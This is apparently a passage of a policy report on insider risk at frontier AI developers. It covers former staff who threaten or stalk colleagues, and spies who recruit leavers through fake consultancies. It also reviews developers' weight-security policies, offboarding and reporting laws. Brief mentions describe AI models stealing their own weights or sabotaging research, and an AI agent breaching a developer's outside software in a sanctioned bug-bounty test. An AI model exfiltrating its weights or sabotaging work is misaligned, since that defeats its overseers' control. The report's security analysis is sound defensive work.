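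The decision is harder if the flaw is a weakness in the model itself that needs six weeks of retraining. Suppose the company can block 90% of attempts to exploit it during those weeks, and believes that paying would reduce the chance of publication in that time from 70% to 40%. That is a benefit if the weakness helps people build weapons. But the company would still have to prepare for publication, and the former employee could ask for more money before the retraining is finished. If blocking 90% of attempts isn't safe enough, the company should restrict or withdraw the model, which protects the public even if he has already shared the method.

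### Threats and stalking

Some former staff want revenge or contact more than money. In July 2026 a federal jury convicted Godwin Obot of threatening to kill a former supervisor and members of her family after she fired him (Ferrise, 2026, *Ex-Defense Finance and Accounting Service Worker Found Guilty of Threatening Boss*). Michael Hagar, whom two companies had dismissed, received 15 years in prison for cyberstalking and threatening former co-workers and law enforcement officials (Department of Justice, *Oregon man sentenced to 15 years in prison for cyberstalking*). Another former employee received 14 months for threatening an executive of a New Jersey company (Department of Justice, *Georgia Man Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison for Making Interstate Threats*).

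No comparable case involving a former employee of a frontier developer has become public. Developers also face violence from outsiders, so they shouldn't assume that an anonymous threat comes from a former employee. A 20-year-old man was charged with attempted murder over the April 2026 firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). He had written about AI's danger to humanity (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026).

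Researchers who study targeted violence distinguish between making a threat and posing one. In a 1999 study of 83 people who had attacked or tried to attack prominent Americans, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil found that fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. A 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters found that people around each shooter had noticed four or five worrying behaviours on average, and that more than half of the shooters had revealed their intentions to someone.

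The most useful warning signs are therefore changes in what a person does:

- growing fixation on one colleague or grievance
- telling a third party about plans to hurt someone
- finding out where a colleague lives, or turning up there
- getting or practising with weapons as the grievance grows
- saying that they have no other way out

None of these proves that someone will become violent, because both studies, like the research on insider theft, looked only at known offenders. A direct threat still needs a prompt response, even though most people who make one don't carry it out.

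A threat assessment team combines what its members each know about a case. It usually includes security, personnel and legal staff, a psychologist trained in this work and a contact in the local police. Someone receives the report and checks for immediate danger. The team then gathers the messages, speaks to the people who received them and looks at what is going wrong in the sender's life, as well as anything that may keep the sender from going further, such as a new job or a pending appeal. The team agrees on a plan, names someone to run it and sets a date to review it.

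One message saying "you ruined my career" on the night of a dismissal probably needs only a note in the file. If a former employee sends the same manager forty messages over three months, ending with a photograph of her street, the team needs to call the police that day, tell her, and arrange protection at her home as well as the office. She should keep the messages but not answer them.

Sometimes the best response is to remove the grievance. If a former employee is furious about a missing final payment, paying it and giving them one patient person to talk to may do more than a stern letter. The team should also leave critics alone, because a former researcher who posts every day that the company is reckless isn't threatening anybody.

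When contact continues, a California employer can ask a court for a workplace violence restraining order on an employee's behalf. A judge can grant a temporary order within about a day and, after a hearing, one lasting up to three years. The employer needs clear and convincing evidence of violence, a credible threat or, since 2025, harassment. The order can forbid contact and keep the person away from the employee's home and workplace, but it can't ban constitutionally protected speech. The US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors seeking a criminal conviction for threatening words must show that the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that the words would be seen as threatening.

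A court order works best on someone who still has something to lose. Brian Spitzberg's 2002 review of stalking research found that people broke about 40% of restraining orders, and that victims thought their situation got worse after about 21% of them. Many of those cases involved former partners, so the figures may differ for former colleagues. According to the Department of Justice, Sumit Garg kept stalking a former roommate despite court orders and time in jail, and stopped only when he was in federal detention. The team should therefore have the employee's protection in place before the former colleague receives the order and learns that the employee has gone to court.

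## Former staff as targets of recruiters, spies and harassers

Former employees can also be targets of threats and of quieter attempts to buy or extract what they know. They are often easier to reach than current staff. A former employee who gets a strange message on a personal account has no security team to ask about it and may be looking for work. Recruiters can also find them through the old job title on their LinkedIn profile.

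Some leavers also need money or resent their former employer. Kevin Mallory, a former US intelligence officer, was behind on his mortgage in 2017 when a Chinese national posing as a headhunter contacted him on LinkedIn and recruited him as a spy. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes his case and judges that officials who have just left their posts are particularly vulnerable (FDD, 2025). Frontier developers pay far better than governments, so money trouble is probably rarer among their leavers. But an engineer on an H-1B work visa generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, which could make a dubious offer look attractive.

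A former employee is usually worth less to a spy than a current one. They should have no access left, and much of what they know will soon be out of date. A spy who wants model weights would do better to recruit someone who still works with them, though a former employee could provide the introduction.

### Offers of paid work

Most official warnings concern fake jobs and consulting. On 3 June 2026 the FBI, MI5 and their counterparts in Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that Chinese intelligence officers were posing as recruiters for invented companies (MI5, *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin*, 2026). The targets include former as well as current government and military staff, according to the Canadian intelligence service (CSIS, *Professional networking sites and online job platforms*, 2026).

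The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes how an approach develops. The right-hand column applies this description to an invented researcher who has left an AI developer.

| Stage | What the recruiter does | What the researcher might see |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Advertises analyst work and ranks applicants by their likely access to secrets | A small consultancy in Singapore admires her papers |
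| Trial report | Asks for a report on a harmless topic | $800 for two pages on published training methods |
| Further requests | Says the client needs more privileged information | $3,000 for her view of which methods big developers have quietly dropped |
| Change of platform | Moves the conversation to an encrypted app | A request to continue on Telegram |
| Payment | Pays through a stranger's account or in cryptocurrency, and offers more for sensitive material | Money from someone she has never met |

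The third request could do real damage, since knowing which methods fail can save a rival months of work. Yet it is only slightly more intrusive than the second, and she may believe she is doing ordinary consulting. Legitimate firms called expert networks arrange paid calls between investors and former employees of the companies they are studying.

*Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, lists warning signs such as flattery, urgency, unusually high pay and a very quick hiring process. These signs are less useful in AI, where genuine recruiters do the same. Better signs are a request for non-public information and a recruiter's refusal to name the client.

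On 10 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that federal authorities had seized 13 fake consulting websites aimed at current and former security clearance holders. The operators allegedly used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. They deny that any foreign government was involved. They had recruits sign confidentiality agreements, which made the firms look genuine and might discourage a worried recruit from seeking advice.

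It is hard to tell how often such approaches work. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications* (2026) counted at least five cases announced in 2025 in which prosecutors accused current or former US government staff of passing sensitive information to foreign intelligence services. It also reported that a suspected front company had offered a former senior State Department official money for an analysis of US plans for Venezuela, weeks before American forces captured the country's president. By then, Max Lesser, an FDD analyst, had found more than 100 websites in a wider network, but no clear indication of how many people had fallen for them.

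Approaches are much more common. British intelligence estimated in 2023 that Chinese state actors had contacted more than 20,000 Britons on LinkedIn, according to FDD. Most of these contacts presumably led nowhere, but even a job application can be useful to a spy. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who ran a fake consultancy for Chinese intelligence, collected more than 400 CVs, over 90% of them from military and government officials with security clearances.

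This evidence mainly concerns governments. The most direct public link to AI is a fake headhunting firm called Dustrategy, whose website once carried a "case study" about an AI researcher. FDD took this as a sign that the firm wanted to recruit such people, and Lesser told reporters that the network behind it was targeting AI researchers as well as former officials (The Japan Times, 2025). That suggests interest in the field, but it doesn't establish that anyone from a frontier developer received an offer.

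### Invitations, friendships and coercion

**Conference invitations** give a stranger a natural reason to ask about someone's work. In 2021, MI5 said that hostile states had used fake profiles to approach at least 10,000 British nationals over five years, and that offers of speaking engagements or travel could lead to recruitment (Security Magazine, *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn*, 2021). An employer would often review an employee's talk and lend a clean laptop for the trip, whereas a former employee may travel with a personal laptop full of old messages.

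**Online friendships** take longer but can be harder to recognise. OpenAI has warned staff that spies may use sexual approaches, according to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), a German news report. The company's briefings include the historical example of Russian agents who sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal article. Both reports concern current employees. Someone who has just lost daily contact with colleagues may be more open to a new friend, but this is a guess.

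A spy can also attack a former employee's accounts without befriending them first. No company security team monitors a former employee's personal email. In 2023, the Justice Department charged two Russians over a hacking campaign that it says targeted current and former employees of US intelligence agencies and defence contractors, among others.

**Threats to relatives abroad** are a known method of coercion, although no public case appears to involve a former employee of a frontier developer. Prosecutors at a 2023 trial in Brooklyn said that people working for the Chinese government had flown a former Chinese official's elderly father to New Jersey to press his son to return to China. A government could use the same pressure to get information from a former employee, who might be afraid to tell anyone because a police investigation could put the family at greater risk.

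A recruiter may be able to **blackmail** former staff over what they have already disclosed, without knowing any secret from their private lives. If the hypothetical researcher reveals something confidential in her second report, the recruiter can threaten to tell her former employer unless she writes a third. The threat is strongest if she expects the employer to sue her immediately.

### Pressure on staff who still work there

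The Financial Times reported on 24 November 2026 that hostile states now target the largest technology companies. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the article, which describes defences such as restricted buildings and the hiring of former intelligence officers. These measures show what the companies fear, but not how often spies succeed. Strider's chief executive compared the targeting of big technology companies with that of countries, but Strider sells intelligence about such threats.

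Anthropic gave investors a similar warning before its stock market listing in November. It said that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there, and that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join. The second statement is weaker evidence because it describes only a possibility, and companies going public list almost every risk they can think of. Neither statement is about former staff.

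The most detailed case of pressure on technology workers comes from Palantir, which makes data software for armed forces and businesses. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced that they had charged Igor D'iu, a Russian national, with stalking a company's employees and acting as an unregistered Russian agent. They didn't name the company, but news outlets identified it as Palantir. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026) quotes prosecutors calling this "a state-sponsored operation to target and harass employees" over the company's help to Ukraine. Maxwell's *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (2026) reports that D'iu has been in custody since 2 November. No court has yet tested the allegations.

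The handlers of a Russian man charged with spying on Palantir employees allegedly sent him profiles of particular employees, with their home addresses, relatives, careers, strengths and weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, reports that the man posed as a food delivery driver to check who lived at the addresses. He also allegedly photographed laptop screens in cafés near the office and carried Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from employees nearby. It is unclear from the court filings whether the handlers obtained any data.

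He also followed one woman for nearly 30 miles from the office, running a red light as she tried to get away. She called 911 and found a police car. When officers traced his rental car, he said he had wanted to ask her on a date. Palantir then gave investigators security footage from earlier days showing the car outside its office.

The reported targets were current employees, and some of the methods would be of little use against former staff, who no longer carry a company laptop. But a profile of someone's home, family and weaknesses stays useful after they resign. If a stranger followed a former employee home, there would also be no office camera footage of the stranger's earlier visits, and the police might more easily believe the story about a date.

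### Harassment after speaking publicly

Strangers may also harass someone for what they have said. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. The Verge reported in March 2021 that she and colleagues who supported her had faced a sustained campaign of online harassment, some of it from anonymous accounts.

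Yoel Roth resigned as Twitter's head of trust and safety in November 2022 and criticised the company publicly. The next month Elon Musk, its new owner, posted a passage from Roth's doctoral thesis and misleadingly suggested that Roth wanted children to have access to adult websites. CNN reported that Roth had fled his home because of threats. He later told Congress that a newspaper had published where he lived and that he had to sell the house. Twitter was not an AI developer, though Musk later founded xAI. The case still shows that a powerful former employer can set off harassment without asking for it.

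People who still work at AI companies face threats too. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of an alleged threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home followed in April 2026. Leaving a developer may not end this risk, because an attacker using an old staff list may not know, or care, who has resigned.

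States also target critics. In 2025, the Justice Department accused two men of plotting to stalk an American resident for exercising his right to free speech. He had criticised China's leader and had no reported connection to AI. The case is relevant mainly to former staff who criticise a foreign government or whose AI policy work annoys one.

### What a developer can offer after departure

The agencies' June bulletin advises people who receive a suspicious approach to contact their institution's corporate security office, but former staff no longer have one. NCSC gives employers better advice on the departure itself, which is to tell people exactly which information is sensitive and to give departing staff easy access to career, financial and mental health support. An AI developer could continue this help after their last day.

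A developer could start by giving former staff a phone number and email address that they can use without a company login, and assigning someone to answer. If 1,000 former employees have the number and one in 20 calls each year, the developer would get about one call a week. The number should keep working after the person who gave it out has also left the company.

A short briefing before the last day can go through an example like the one in the table, adapted to the leaver's field. Afterwards, the developer could send occasional messages naming fake firms that have contacted other former staff. The developer should also make clear that taking a new job, speaking at conferences and doing honest consulting are fine, or people will ignore the warnings.

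California residents can make a single free request for all registered data brokers to delete their personal data. Brokers had to begin processing these requests in August 2026. Public property records and old news articles will remain, so someone facing a serious threat may also need cameras, a safer place to stay or help dealing with the police. The threat assessment team that protects current staff can arrange these for a former employee whose danger comes from their old job.

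Former staff may need legal help because some protections end with employment. A California employer can request a workplace restraining order to protect an employee, but a former employee would probably have to apply personally for a civil harassment order. The developer could pay for a lawyer of the former employee's choice. It should offer this to former staff who criticize it on the same terms as everyone else, and never in exchange for silence.

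A developer also needs a way for former staff to report contact without fear of blame. Suppose a former researcher realises, after writing her second report for a consultancy, that the consultancy is fake. The developer could promise not to sue her if she stops writing, keeps the messages and says what she disclosed before the developer finds out on its own. It would learn which method had leaked and could warn others about the firm, and the recruiter would lose most of the power to blackmail her. The promise shouldn't cover someone who knowingly sold secrets. Because it can't prevent a prosecution, she should be able to speak to her own lawyer before coming forward.

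A thief might use such a promise as cover by confessing to something small. This risk seems modest compared with hearing nothing from honest people, because the confession would draw attention to a contact the thief would rather hide.

### Keeping help from becoming surveillance

Former staff could reasonably suspect that a friendly call from the security team is a way of checking on them. The American Prospect describes an Anthropic job advertisement for a specialist to investigate threats and help employees stay ahead of them. The advertisement lists activism as a threat, alongside terrorism, crime and the targeting of AI companies by states. A former employee who now campaigns for stricter regulation might therefore wonder whether the company is offering protection or gathering information on them.

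Former staff have more reason to distrust a company's offer of help when the team that helps them also investigates staff. OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of the three safety staff it dismissed in 2026. A former employee who had heard about that might not want to hand over a phone so that the company could examine a suspicious message.

Asking for consent would address part of the objection. The developer could offer each kind of help separately, let people withdraw at any time, and promise not to follow the social media accounts or new jobs of those who decline. An agreement signed on the last day isn't entirely voluntary, since the person may still be waiting for a final payment or a reference, so it would be better to ask again a month or two later. The staff who provide support should also keep their records from leak investigators.

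Some of the former staff most at risk will never call a company they have fallen out with. An independent body could reach more of them. Several developers could fund it for a fixed number of years in advance, so that none could cut off funding after an awkward case. One existing model is the digital security helpline that the nonprofit Access Now runs around the clock for activists and journalists.

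With the leaver's agreement, the body could tell developers the name of the fake firm and the kind of information it wanted, but not who had reported it. It would also have to be careful with details that could identify the leaver, since "someone who left the evaluation team in May" may describe only one person. The body would need clear exceptions to confidentiality for immediate danger to life and for court orders, and it should explain them at the start of the first call.

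The drawback for developers is that they would learn less, and later. If a leaver revealed an unfixed flaw, the body could urge the leaver to let it warn the company but couldn't force them to agree. The body would also be a tempting target for hostile intelligence services, because it would hold a list of worried former AI staff and what they had disclosed. It should record as little as it can and delete most of that once a case is closed.

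## What frontier developers do now and how far outsiders can check it

Frontier developers have published a fair amount about how they protect model weights, less about insiders, and very little about former staff. Much of the detail about them comes from lawsuits and prosecutions, where a company has to explain what it did.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers insiders briefly. Delaney and colleagues quote a line from it about making safeguards robust to malicious actors "either internal or external", as well as to misaligned models. In June 2024 OpenAI also described how it controls access to its research systems. More than one person has to approve a request for access to stored weights, and the approval expires unless someone renews it. The expiry helps when staff leave, though OpenAI didn't say how long an approval lasts.

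Outsiders know of other measures only from press reports. The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the company's plans, reported that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, installed turnstiles and closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces". OpenAI also separates its private meeting rooms from its public ones and controls entry to each differently, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). If prosecutors are right that Abdulrahman Alfozan had no authority to enter the conference room where OpenAI found a recorder, OpenAI already had a rule about who could go in, but nothing stopped him. A turnstile can enforce such a rule, as long as the company cancels the badges of people who leave.

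Two of OpenAI's senior security appointments are public. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became its global head of corporate security in August 2025, more than a year before the recorder was found. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, has sat on OpenAI's board since 2024.

OpenAI's job advertisements give a better idea of the daily work. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about the recruitment drive, compares two of them. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year. It is now advertising for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. The senior investigator would run investigations lasting months, piece together evidence from logs,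 access records and interviews, and check suppliers as well as staff.

None of these measures is specific to leavers. The public evidence on leavers is mainly OpenAI's changes to its exit agreements in 2024 and its allegation that a former employee sent device files to personal accounts. If the allegation is true, OpenAI can trace at least some transfers afterward. Outsiders don't know how quickly OpenAI closes a leaver's accounts, whether it reviews every leaver's recent activity, or how many people can read its weights.

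### Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a stricter security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) and published some of the measures involved. Two people have to authorise access to model weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Both make theft harder for an employee acting alone, including one who is about to resign.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it also uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Dave Luber, formerly the National Security Agency's cybersecurity director, also joined. The council can offer useful advice, but its existence is very weak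 evidence about whether Anthropic revokes a departing engineer's cloud key on time.

The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had hired people from US intelligence agencies to monitor its employees, in jobs dealing with "internal risk". That fits an advertisement described by Huxiu for an insider risk investigator, who would handle technical alerts, run cases from start to finish, conduct "sensitive interviews" and look into outsiders who target employees. Having one person investigate both staff and outsiders is efficient, but an employee who has received a strange offer may hesitate to report it to someone who investigates staff.

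*All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it had gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and might do so again. The quoted passage is too general to show whether any of the gaps involve insiders.

As with OpenAI, the clearest public statements about Anthropic's former staff concern what they may say. The company dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in 2024. Outsiders don't know how it revokes departing employees' access.

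### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

**Google DeepMind** links its security recommendations to RAND's levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's scale first deals with insiders at SL3, so the SL2 recommendation for models that could help with biological weapons doesn't require much protection against staff.

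Google as a whole has a longer public record on departing staff than any other developer, mostly because prosecutors have described its cases. After Linwei Ding resigned, Google cut off his access and searched his past activity. It revoked Samaneh Ghandali's access when its systems detected her alleged transfers. Both cases date from 2023, and neither engineer is known to have worked at DeepMind, so they show only what Google's security team could do then, once a case had attracted attention. Google has also confirmed that it uses non-competes selectively.

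**Meta** said in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework that it would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and to a small number of experts if the risk was critical. The Financial Times reported that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This probably reduces what Meta's future leavers will know, because staff from other parts of the company can't come across research by chance in the building. It does less about leavers from inside the lab, who know the most.

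**xAI**'s 2025 risk management framework set the modest goal of preventing a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its critical model information. Its lawsuit against Xuechen Li reveals far more about how it handles departing staff. xAI showed the court the certificate that departing staff sign, and described the routine log review that found the alleged copying ten days after Li's last day. OpenAI has claimed that some former xAI staff kept receiving company information in group chats, which would suggest weaker controls than xAI's account implies. Both companies were trying to win a case when they described xAI's practices.

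**Microsoft** promised in its February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. It said it would restrict who can access the weights of its most capable models and keep its access lists up to date, which should include removing people who have left. Microsoft's compliance documents for Microsoft 365, its office software, describe a system that automatically removes engineers' access when they change jobs or leave. It is unclear whether the same system covers the teams that train its AI models.

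### Which insiders Anthropic's standard covers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is unusually clear about which insiders the company does not claim to stop. The version in force from May 2025 promised robust controls under ASL-3 against "basic" insiders, meaning those without access to systems that process model weights. It excluded state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have such access permanently or can request it for a limited time.

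The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. It would include a careless engineer with a login to the training cluster but not a highly skilled hacker in the recruitment team, who would count as a basic insider.

Anthropic added the exclusion of sophisticated insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced it was applying ASL-3, and presented it as a minor change. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt objected that the company had quietly weakened its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. He noted that Anthropic hadn't explained what counted as a system that processes weights, so the excluded group might include a large share of its technical staff. He also doubted that a company that couldn't stop its own employees could keep out organised criminals, whom the standard still covered, since criminals often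 break in by taking over an employee's account.

That last objection seems the most serious. A developer may reasonably decide that it can't yet stop a trusted engineer who turns against it. But anyone who steals that engineer's password gets much of the same access, so excluding the engineer from the threats it tries to stop also excludes some outsiders. The two-person rule for weights reduces this problem, since a thief would need to take over two accounts or deceive a second person.

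A second dispute concerned people who don't work for Anthropic. Its models run in data centres belonging to companies such as Amazon and Google, and a critic argued that a corporate espionage team at one of those companies could access the weights with help from that company's executives. The policy said Anthropic would defend against corporate espionage teams, so the critic concluded that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own standard.

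An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was out of scope, because anyone with authorised access to the machines counts as an insider, whoever employs them. The employee said that the main worry about models of that ability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that risk. They also promised to push for clearer wording in the next version. The critic estimated that this definition excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have guessed 50 to 100.

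The difference matters a lot if those guesses are roughly right. Suppose each person has a 0.01% chance of stealing the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then about 0.7% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500. Many of the 2,500 probably couldn't copy the weights, because someone can have access to a machine that processes weights without being able to export them. A developer could settle much of the argument by publishing how many people have access to such machines and how many can export the weights.

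Anthropic kept the exclusion in its February 2026 risk report, published the same month as the third version of its policy. Delaney and colleagues quote its explanation that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is franker than the reason in the 2025 policy, which excluded the most capable attackers on the grounds that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. That earlier reason has also become weaker as models have improved. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, which it was already using internally in February 2026, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

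By Anthropic's own account, its standard did not cover the employees best placed to steal its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies are broadly at SL3, which is meant to cover insiders. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, and may describe companies' defences against criminals more accurately than their defences against staff. Anthropic often revises its policy and risk reports, so the latest version of each is the best guide to its present position.

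The definitions also mean that Anthropic's promise arguably covers a former weights engineer only if the company has revoked all her access. An engineer who works with weights belongs to the excluded group until her access ends. After that she is an outsider who knows how the storage works, and the standard should apply to her. But if the company forgets to revoke one of her keys, she still has access and arguably remains excluded.

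### What the hiring figures show

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, counted 33 counterintelligence roles at Anthropic in 2026 up to mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. At OpenAI the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Ma, citing a Reuters compilation, describes the figures as people hired, but Huxiu uses a Chinese term that can mean either hiring or job openings.

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) notes that AI companies guard their strategies but their hiring pages are public. An advertisement is good evidence that a company wants to do something, but weaker evidence that anyone is doing it yet, because the company may not fill the job. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply. Most of the salaries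 fall between $200,000 and $500,000.

Even if all 33 are people who have started work, "counterintelligence" is a broad label that can cover jobs that have little to do with departing staff. For example, Anthropic has advertised for a threat-intelligence engineer, who tracks outside hacking groups and writes rules to detect them. Both companies have also been growing, so more investigators don't necessarily mean more investigators per employee.

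Investigators also tend to start work once something already looks wrong. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the arrest in the OpenAI hidden-recorder case, researchers argued for tighter controls on what employees can access, which apply to everyone, including people nobody suspects. The rise in hiring suggests that both developers take insider threats more seriously now than in 2024. It can't show whether they handle ordinary departures well, and the advertised duties Huxiu describes don't mention former staff.

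### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". They must also say how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and send the state a summary of those assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text.

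Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer must follow whatever it publishes, and California can fine it for false statements or for breaking its own framework. This gives published promises some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. A developer that promises to close every leaver's access within an hour could break the law by taking two hours, but it would face little legal risk if it had promised only "appropriate access controls".

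Developers may also redact details to protect trade secrets or security. In California they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator, unlike the public, could therefore compare the published version with the full text later.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to protect against insider threats, including models that steal their own weights or sabotage research. The measures include running background checks on people who could access unreleased weights and providing training in how to recognise and report insider threats. Signatories must describe all their security measures to the European AI Office, so the office should know considerably more than the public does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed the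 chapter. Meta declined, though the AI Act still applies to it.

These rules include little about departures. SB 53's wording covers both internal and external parties, so it includes a former employee with a working key. But a developer could describe its security at length without mentioning how it closes accounts. Incident reporting doesn't fill this gap, because SB 53's definition of a critical incident excludes thefts of weights that hurt nobody and forgotten accounts that nobody misused.

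Listed companies in the United States must describe in their annual reports how they manage serious cybersecurity risks. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, so its first annual report may give more detail than its listing documents, although companies usually keep these descriptions general.

### A proposal for confidential reports on insiders

In April 2026 Delaney and colleagues proposed a standard report that would satisfy the Californian, New York and EU rules together. Whenever a developer started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this was safe. Half of the report would cover AI models that misbehave on their own, and the other half would cover insiders' means, motive and opportunity.

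The proposal is about employees and contractors with privileged access, and its list of evidence on insiders has no item on people who have left. A developer could extend it fairly easily:

| Factor | What the proposal asks for | What a developer could add about leavers |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of how much internal models help someone cause harm, compared with public ones | How many serious flaws known to leavers remain unfixed |
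| Motive | Vetting for high-risk jobs; breaches of security rules; how many people the company flagged | How many leavers the company flagged, and how many it then cleared |
| Opportunity | How many people have each kind of access; monitoring; limits on copying; tests that simulate an insider working with a state | Accounts, keys and agents still open after their owners left, and the longest delay in closing one |

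The figures on access would be especially useful. Delaney and colleagues want approximate counts of the people who can use a model, retrain it or access its weights, and a separate count for models without the usual safety filters. The counts would also cover the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company might guard less carefully once it stops selling them.

The figures on motive are harder to interpret. The proposal treats a low number of flagged employees, alongside thorough vetting, as evidence of safety. But a developer that flagged 2 of its 4,000 employees might have unusually trustworthy staff, or it might be bad at noticing problems. The number is much more informative if the developer also reports how often its monitoring caught staff who pretended to steal files as a test.

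Delaney and colleagues plan to put most of the insider half in a confidential annex for regulators, and there are good reasons to do so. An employee who knows that an alarm sounds at 10 gigabytes will copy 9. Figures about small groups could also identify individuals.

Secrecy makes the report harder to check, though. Thousands of employees can compare a public claim with what they see at work, and some will object if it is false. Only its writers and a few officials can check a confidential annex this way, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on regulators' ability to assess what they receive. A large collection of such annexes would also attract spies, so regulators would need good security.

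It is probably sensible for developers to publish results but not methods. A developer would do little harm by publishing that about 60 people can copy its weights, or that it closed 98% of leavers' accounts within an hour and took nine days to close the slowest. A thief would learn almost nothing useful from these numbers, while customers, employees and rival developers could see whether they improve. Alarm thresholds, the names of monitored systems and details of unfixed weaknesses belong in the annex.

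### What outsiders can check today

OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 audits, in which an accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data. Auditors commonly check a sample of former staff to see whether the company removed their access on time. This may be the only regular outside test of offboarding at these companies, but it has large gaps. The audit usually covers the services that businesses buy, not necessarily the research systems that hold unreleased weights. Customers normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the full report. A small sample can also miss rare failures, as in the earlier example of 25 departures.

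Independent hackers provide a different kind of check. Cathedral, a security company founded by four former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, took part in Anthropic's programme for reporting vulnerabilities. It targeted the outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer records and IT, rather than Anthropic's own systems. According to Huxiu, Cathedral's AI agent took less than 12 hours to reach meeting notes, staff pay, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that the incident affected a limited number of systems and didn't involve weights or code.

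This matters for leavers because companies most easily forget to close accounts on outside software. The personnel system is also a useful target in itself, since it may show who has just resigned, what they earned and how to contact them. But a test like Cathedral's shows only that someone found a way in, not how many other ways exist or whether the company closes its leavers' accounts.

Former staff are another source of information, because they know how a company works from the inside and some are free to talk. AsiaOne reports that some former OpenAI employees were not surprised when the company disclosed the hidden recorder. But former employees' knowledge goes out of date, and those with complaints may be more willing to speak to reporters.

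Court cases provide the most detailed evidence, since lawyers can demand documents and question people under oath. They are also unrepresentative, because departures that go smoothly never reach court.

The table below lists the main offboarding steps and the public evidence that each developer has taken them. A single case shows that a developer took the step at least once, but the developer may not do so for everyone. A blank doesn't mean that the developer skips the step or has never described it.

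| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, including DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends access | Access to weights expires unless renewed (company, 2024) | | Cut off Ding after he resigned (prosecutors) | | | Automatic for Microsoft 365 engineers (company) |
| Reviews recent activity for copying | Alleges that it traced one former employee's transfers | | Searched Ding's past activity (prosecutors) | | Log review ten days after Li left (its lawsuit) | |
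| Gets a signed statement that files are returned | | | Only in investigations (prosecutors) | | Exit certificate (its lawsuit) | |
| Recovers copied files | | | | | Demand letter and court order against Li (court records) | |
| Changes shared passwords and keys | | | | | | |
| Stops or reassigns the leaver's AI agents and jobs | | | | | | |
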